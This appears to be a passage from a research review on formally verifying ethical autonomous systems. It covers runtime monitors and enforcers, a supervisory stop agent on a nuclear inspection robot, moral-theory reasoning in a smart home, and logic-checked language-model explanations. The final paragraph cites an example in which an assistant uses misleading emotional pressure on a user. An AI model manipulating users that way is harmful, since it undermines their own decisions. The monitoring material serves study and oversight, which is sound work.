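Proofs like the three-task one hold only while the world fits their assumptions. Bremner and colleagues describe a way to check this while a system is running, developed by Dennis, Fisher and others. The developers write down their assumptions as a "trace expression", a formal description of the sequences of events that can occur. Software turns the expression into both the environment model that AJPF uses and a monitor that runs alongside the finished system. If the monitor detects a sequence that the expression does not allow, the proof no longer applies, and the system can react. For example, if a proof assumed that people stop when a robot blocks their way, the monitor could raise an alarm if somebody walked around the robot.

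Fisher and colleagues propose something similar for faults in the system itself. The robot would have a model of its own components and another of the limits within which a regulator certified it. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the agent can conclude that the sensor is faulty, tell the operator and rely on other sensors. A sensor that reports on time but gives wrong readings is harder to detect. Fisher and colleagues deal with how a system notices that it has left its limits or is about to, but not with how it gets back within them.

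There is some evidence that monitors work on real hardware. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), the report of a workshop Dennis and Fisher took part in, describes tests on a robotic arm for catching space debris. The monitors detected faults that the engineers had introduced deliberately. The tests also showed that the physical arm had trouble with some requirements it had seemed to meet in simulation.

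Other researchers let the monitor enforce ethical rules. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, wrote nine rules for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. Under one rule, if a patient asks for food outside mealtimes, the robot explains why they can't eat yet. If the patient's glucose is low, it instead gives them an approved snack and informs the nurse. When a rule applies, a program called the enforcer overrides the robot's planned tasks. In simulation and on a real robot, the enforcer kept the robot's behaviour within the rules with negligible delay.

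The enforcer does not simulate and compare options as Bremner's robot does, so bad predictions cannot cause it to make mistakes. But its designers have to foresee every exception, whereas Bremner's decision module can rank any tasks that the simulator can score. One clear advantage of the enforcer is that it runs the same formal model that its developers checked for errors and conflicts, so they do not have to trust a separate translation. De Sanctis and colleagues accept that if the rules leave something out, the robot may behave unacceptably with nothing to correct it.

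### Nuclear inspection and assurance cases

Dennis's recent work on nuclear inspection robots also puts a supervisor over an unverified system. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025), in *Safe-ROS*, took a four-wheeled robot that finds its way with standard navigation software and added a Gwendolen agent with a single plan: if an obstacle is too close, stop. The limit was 5 centimetres. AJPF checked

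□(B too_close → ◇ B stopped)

or, in words: whenever the agent believes it is too close to an obstacle, it eventually believes it has stopped.

This proves less than it might seem to. The original requirement was to stop immediately, which AJPF cannot express. As soon as the agent sends the stop command, it also adds the belief that it has stopped, without measuring its speed. In the researchers' printed code, the environment model sometimes reports "stopped" but never "too close". If that code is the whole model, the property holds trivially, because the situation it describes never occurs.

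The other evidence is more solid. Using Dafny, a language with a built-in proof checker, the researchers proved that the component that passes on speed commands replaces them with zero whenever the agent has requested a stop. This proof, too, is about a model of the component rather than the Python program itself. In a simulated nuclear store, the agent had to stop the robot many times, even after the researchers adjusted the navigation software. In the laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's path, and it stopped every time. But the agent and the navigation software shared a computer and a laser scanner, so a fault in either device could disable both programs. Benjumea and colleagues also point out that a robot that stops next to a hazard is not necessarily safe, and that a full safety argument would have to define safe states and explain how the robot recovers.

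Engineers call such an argument an assurance case. It breaks down a broad claim, such as that a robot is safe enough to use, into smaller claims and links each one to evidence. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, including Dennis, generate part of an assurance case automatically. Their example is a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops when it passes a second. They checked the robot's logic with one model checker and used another, PRISM, to calculate risks, such as the probability that it enters a forbidden zone. Whenever someone changes the properties to be checked, their software runs PRISM again and rewrites the matching part of the argument.

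They also want runtime monitors to feed into the case, so that a claim automatically reopens when the robot's surroundings violate one of its assumptions, but so far they have built only the design stage. Dennis and several of the same colleagues built another tool, ECV2, which combines proofs, simulations and logs of physical experiments. According to the abstract in *Dennis BibTeX References*, her publication list, it flags measurements on which the methods disagree. They demonstrated it on nine measurements for a nuclear inspection robot, comparing PRISM's results with those of a simulation.

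## Whether the ethical rules themselves are right

A proof that an agent follows its ethical policy still holds if the policy is bad. Even a good policy may suit only some situations. Ethan uses a fixed ranking for each context, which someone else must supply. It must also be in exactly one context at a time.

### Rules that change with the context

In *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts* (2021), Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues describe Juno, a BDI agent with a built-in ethical reasoner called HERA, which can apply different moral theories. The agent has a default model that lists its possible actions, their consequences, and how good or bad each consequence is (its utility). Each context consists of a logical condition, such as "it is night", and a set of changes to the model, such as new utilities. On every cycle, the agent returns to the default model and applies the changes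 for every context whose condition it believes is true. HERA then works out which actions are permissible.

Suppose a smart home turns off a light whenever doing so has a total utility above 0. Saving electricity adds 1. Poor visibility subtracts 10 in the evening, when people need to see, but nothing at night. Turning off the light therefore scores 1 − 10 = −9 in the evening, so the light stays on, and 1 at night, so it goes off.

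Unlike Ethan, Juno can be in several contexts at once, such as night and fire. But the designers must ensure that contexts which can overlap never assign different utilities to the same thing. This avoids conflicts between contexts, and Dennis and her colleagues left the problem of resolving them to future work.

Dennis and her colleagues tried two moral theories in a smart home that could turn on the lights, turn on a games console or evacuate the house. The utilitarian version adds up the utilities of each action's consequences and permits only the actions with the highest total. The Kantian version follows Kant's principle of not treating a person merely as a means. In HERA, an action that affects someone on the way to its goal is permitted only if the goal also benefits that person.

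The two versions differ when noisy children disturb a parent. The utilitarian house turns on the console to keep the children quiet, whether the parent wants to watch television or wrap Christmas presents. The Kantian house does so only when the parent wants to wrap presents, because the children benefit from those. The Kantian principle can only rule actions out. On a quiet evening it permits all of them, so the house would be as likely to start an evacuation as to turn on the lights. The researchers therefore used the utilitarian reasoner to choose among the permitted actions, which makes the Kantian house partly utilitarian.

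Users may want to change the rules themselves, for instance if they change their minds about screen time. Some requirements should hold whatever they choose. Using AJPF, the researchers proved one such requirement for both versions:

□(B fire → ◇ D evacuate)

D means that the agent has attempted an action, so the formula requires the agent to eventually attempt an evacuation whenever it believes there is a fire. AJPF checked every combination of contexts and every order in which they could change. If a user's new rules broke the requirement, AJPF would return a situation in which the house did not attempt an evacuation. But the formula covers only the attempt, so a house that announced an evacuation without turning on the lights would satisfy it, even if nobody could see the way out.

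### The house that would not evacuate

With another moral theory, the principle of double effect, the house did not evacuate. The principle comes from Catholic theology and deals with actions that have both good and bad effects. Roughly, it permits such an action if the good outweighs the bad, and the bad effect is neither intended nor a means to the good one. The Juno team could not agree on how to fix the failure to evacuate. Dennis and Fisher first published the example in 2024.

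In the example, there is a fire at night, and people can see to leave only if the lights are on. Having the lights on has a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of 10. The developers expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate people. But HERA counts one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first, and without the lights nobody would have reached safety. The house therefore ruled out turning on the lights as a bad means to a good end, and would have done so however large the benefit.

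Dennis and Fisher blame this condition alone, but their printed model fails two of the other four as well, if everything without a listed utility counts as 0:

| Condition | Turning on the lights and evacuating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The action itself is not bad | Both actions have utility 0 | Pass |
| No intended consequence is bad | The lights being on is intended, with utility −1 | Fail |
| Some intended consequence is good | The intended consequences have utilities −1 and 0 | Fail |
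| Nothing bad is a means to something good | The lights (−1) are a means to safety (10) | Fail |
| The total utility is positive | 10 − 1 = 9 | Pass |

The third condition fails because the model lists leaving the house as the intended consequence of evacuating, but gives a utility only to being safe. The same failure would block an evacuation even in daylight, so the printed model, a simplified version, is probably missing an entry. None of the alternatives is permissible on these figures either, and a Juno agent does nothing when it has no permissible action.

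Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be neutral, and the electricity use would still be bad but would not help anyone escape. This would satisfy the condition about means. It would also satisfy the one about bad intentions if neutral consequences are acceptable, which the paper's wording allows but its formula does not. The third condition would still fail unless the model also listed safety as an intended consequence.

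The repair leaves the fire, the lights and the people unchanged, so whether the house is allowed to evacuate the people depends on where the designer puts the cost of electricity in the model.

### Why approval is not enough

One argument for explicit rules is that stakeholders can read and approve them, which would make the system correct by construction. Dennis had hoped for a way to let governments or householders sign off a system's ethics. She and Fisher argue that the smart home shows such approval is not enough. The entries in the model looked straightforward, but the developers did not foresee their consequences, and most stakeholders have less practice at working out what a set of rules implies.

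Dennis and Fisher therefore want to verify systems even after stakeholders have approved them, and they describe two kinds of property to check. One is that the program implements its moral theory correctly, which often means it always chooses the least unethical option. Their example is the check on the robot that followed Asimov's laws. The house that would not evacuate could pass such a check, because it applied the principle of double effect as programmed.

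The other kind of property is that the rules themselves are right. To check this, developers choose scenarios in which they know what the system should do, and verify that it does it. They did this for the emergency landing of Ethan's aircraft. Similarly, the smart home should evacuate if there is a fire, whatever the time of day and whatever else is happening. This check catches the mistake that was missed during approval, but only if someone thinks of the right scenario.

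Checking scenarios also works only where people agree on the answer. In the best-known trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person. People disagree about what to do, and small changes in how the problem is presented can change their answers. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge that it is hard to specify what to prove if nobody can define the correct output. Scenario checks are still useful for showing that a system gets the easy cases right.

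De Sanctis and colleagues interviewed experts about whether the rules for their rehabilitation-centre robot were clear, complete, correct and in line with ethical values. The experts were academics in areas such as logic, formal verification, software engineering and the ethics of autonomous systems. They had the expertise to notice a contradiction, but a nurse or a patient might be more likely to notice a missing rule.

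### Stealing insulin

Ethan and Juno both treat the consequences of an action as known, and neither has a general way to handle disagreement between moral theories. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) addresses both problems with a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines every way a decision could turn out and asks whether, looking back, it was a mistake. An outcome counts against the decision only if another option could have turned out better and had better prospects at the time. For example, someone who gives up an apple to toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii, and loses, has made no mistake, because the coin toss had better prospects than the apple.

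This procedure works with many moral theories, including several at once. Philosophers have not agreed on a single correct theory, and Kolker and his colleagues did not think it was their place to choose one for machines.

Their example was a library system that could recommend a useful book to a student the night before a test, but only by using other students' borrowing records. If all that matters is whether the student passes, the system recommends the book, because this raises the chance of passing from 30% to 54%. When the researchers added a rule against misusing data, every outcome of recommending the book was open to criticism. Ignoring the book was open to criticism only if the student failed, a 70% chance, so the system ignored it.

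Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, extended the method from single decisions to sequences of them. They used an old dilemma in which Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In a simple version, his next delivery is two hours away and he has a 60% chance of dying in each hour, so his chance of surviving if he waits is 0.4² = 16%. If he steals, there is a 60% chance that both live, a 15% chance that only Hal dies, a 15% chance that only Carla dies, and a 10% chance that both die. If each death counts as −10, the expected utility is −5 for stealing and −8.4 for waiting. A utilitarian would therefore steal, while someone who believes stealing is always wrong would wait.

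The planner compares complete policies, which specify what Hal does at each step. For each possible outcome of a policy, it checks under each moral theory whether another policy could have led to a better outcome and had better prospects. It then chooses the policy with the lowest "non-acceptability", which is roughly the probability of an outcome that is open to criticism, added up over the theories. Stakeholders can rank the theories so that a lower-ranked theory doesn't count against a policy that is better under a higher-ranked one.

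In the main experiment, time passes in ten-minute steps, Hal may be caught on the way, and he can leave money for Carla. The policy depended on the theories and their ranking:

| Moral theories | What Hal does | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, ranked equally | Steals | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare above Carla's | Steals | 0 |
| Carla's welfare above Hal's | Waits | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing, ranked equally | Steals | 0.237 |
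| Hal's welfare and a ban on stealing without compensation, both above Carla's welfare | Steals and leaves as much money as he can | 0.147 |

A score above 0 indicates a moral dilemma, because even the best policy can end in an outcome that is open to criticism. Where a score in this table is 0, it is only because someone has already decided whose life comes first, so the 0 does not mean that the dilemma is solved.

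The researchers say that the non-acceptability score partly recovers when Hal pays compensation. But that test also ranked Carla's welfare below Hal's. In the tests without a rule about stealing, the same change in ranking cut the score from 0.109 to 0, so it may explain much of the improvement.

Kolker and his colleagues tested the planner by running it and did not use AJPF to prove anything about it. The planner took less than a tenth of a second on a problem with 286 combinations of state and time, but they expect the time and memory it needs to grow exponentially. They recommend it for small problems that need more ethical scrutiny.

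### Whose values, and what else the method could serve

Dennis and her co-authors raise several objections to their own work. In the Juno paper, they ask whose ethics the system captures, and especially whom the developers leave out when they consult stakeholders. They also ask when society's values should override an individual's, and what protects people if the rules fail to capture their values.

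Verification partly answers the question about society's values. If a society decides that every smart home must evacuate its occupants in a fire, AJPF can check that a householder's preferences never override that requirement. But it can't determine which requirements deserve that protection or who should set them.

Another objection is that the same techniques could produce deliberately unethical systems. AJPF could prove that an aircraft always protects property before people as easily as it could prove the opposite. Dennis and her colleagues reply that clear, readable rules make it harder to develop and use such a system unnoticed, but accept that this does not prevent misuse. The reply depends on outsiders being able to see the rules, but the Ethan team thought it could be undesirable to reveal an aircraft's ethical policy even to its own planner.

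Their broadest warning is that people may mistake this kind of work for "a complete solution to the question of ethical artificial intelligence". They call it "one piece of the solution" and say that the psychological, philosophical and social problems remain. This fits Dennis's view that people are responsible for what these machines do. It also suggests that the proofs could do harm if a manufacturer claimed that "verified" means "ethical".

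### Learned systems and language models

Dennis and Fisher think that knowing which properties to look for is useful even for purely learned systems, which developers may be able to test but not formally verify. They also suggest that a system that learns its users' values as explicit rules could check itself against standard scenarios while running and warn people if its users' preferences seemed to conflict with ordinary ethics.

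Systems that learn their behaviour still raise the question of whose values to use. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) reviews papers on systems that learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. (It gives the number of papers as 62 in one place and 48 in another.) Most of the papers did not state their ethical assumptions or say who had decided what was right. Researchers often built the ethics into the reward, so their judgements still shaped the system, but in a form that is harder to inspect than a ranked list.

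The reviewers warn against "anecdotal ethics", the practice of developing methods around the developers' own moral judgements. Some examples had little to do with ethics, such as a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes. In two papers, researchers trained a program to play "vegan" Pac-Man, in which eating the ghosts is wrong. Few research teams used the same examples, and they usually compared their systems with ones that had no ethics, so it is hard to tell which approach works best.

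Dennis has also used logic to check the explanations that language models produce. *Enhancing Ethical Explanations of Large Language Models through Iterative Symbolic Refinement* (2024), which she co-wrote with Quan, Valentino and others, describes a system called Logic-Explainer. Given a statement such as "I crushed the frog", GPT-3.5 names the moral principle that the action violates and explains why. It then translates the explanation into logical rules, and a separate solver program tries to prove the violation from them. If the proof fails, GPT-3.5 adds missing premises and reconsiders its answer. The system also drops facts that the proof did not need.

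After three rounds, the share of logically valid explanations rose from 40% to 65% on 166 easier statements and from 32% to 55% on 145 harder ones. With ordinary step-by-step prompting, the shares were 23% and 10%. But the system improved much less at identifying the right principle. On the easier statements it scored 57.6 out of 100, compared with 54.5 for step-by-step prompting and 85.1 for humans. An explanation counts as valid if the solver reaches the same conclusion as the model, even if both are wrong.

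The solver also accepts approximate matches between words. In the frog example, it links "pushing force" to "physical harm" because the terms are similar enough. This kind of reasoning is much looser than an AJPF proof. The researchers say that the system cannot reason precisely about dilemmas, and that people from other cultures might judge the same statements differently.

Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, used a stricter program, the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL, on general reasoning instead of ethics. Here too, a language model translates an explanation into logic, and when a proof fails, it uses the failed step to revise the explanation. Because anything can be proved from contradictory premises, the system also checks for contradictions by trying to prove a falsehood from the explanation. With DeepSeek-V3,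 it produced provable explanations for 95% of examples in the easiest set and 73% in the hardest, up from 69% and 31% with the team's previous system.

Newer models would probably do better than the ones in these two studies. But the prover can confirm only that a conclusion follows from the premises, and the language model both writes and translates those premises. If the model wrongly assumes that an action harms nobody, the conclusion will rest on that mistake even if the proof is valid.

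Drechsler and Plump would use their Ethan-like comparisons during a model's development, instead of only to filter its actions afterwards. The results would become training examples or feedback, and ties would show where the model might need more examples. A language model could also draft formal rules from written policies, for experts to approve. So far, the two researchers have written a small program that compares actions, but have not trained a model this way.

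They consider it unrealistic to verify the internal workings of an arbitrary language model with current techniques. They would instead check the parts around it, such as its use of tools and its safety-critical decisions. Even then, something has to translate a conversation into terms the checker can use. In one of their examples, an assistant uses misleading emotional pressure to influence a user's decision. The checker can rank this below honest advice only if another part of the system has already identified it as manipulation.
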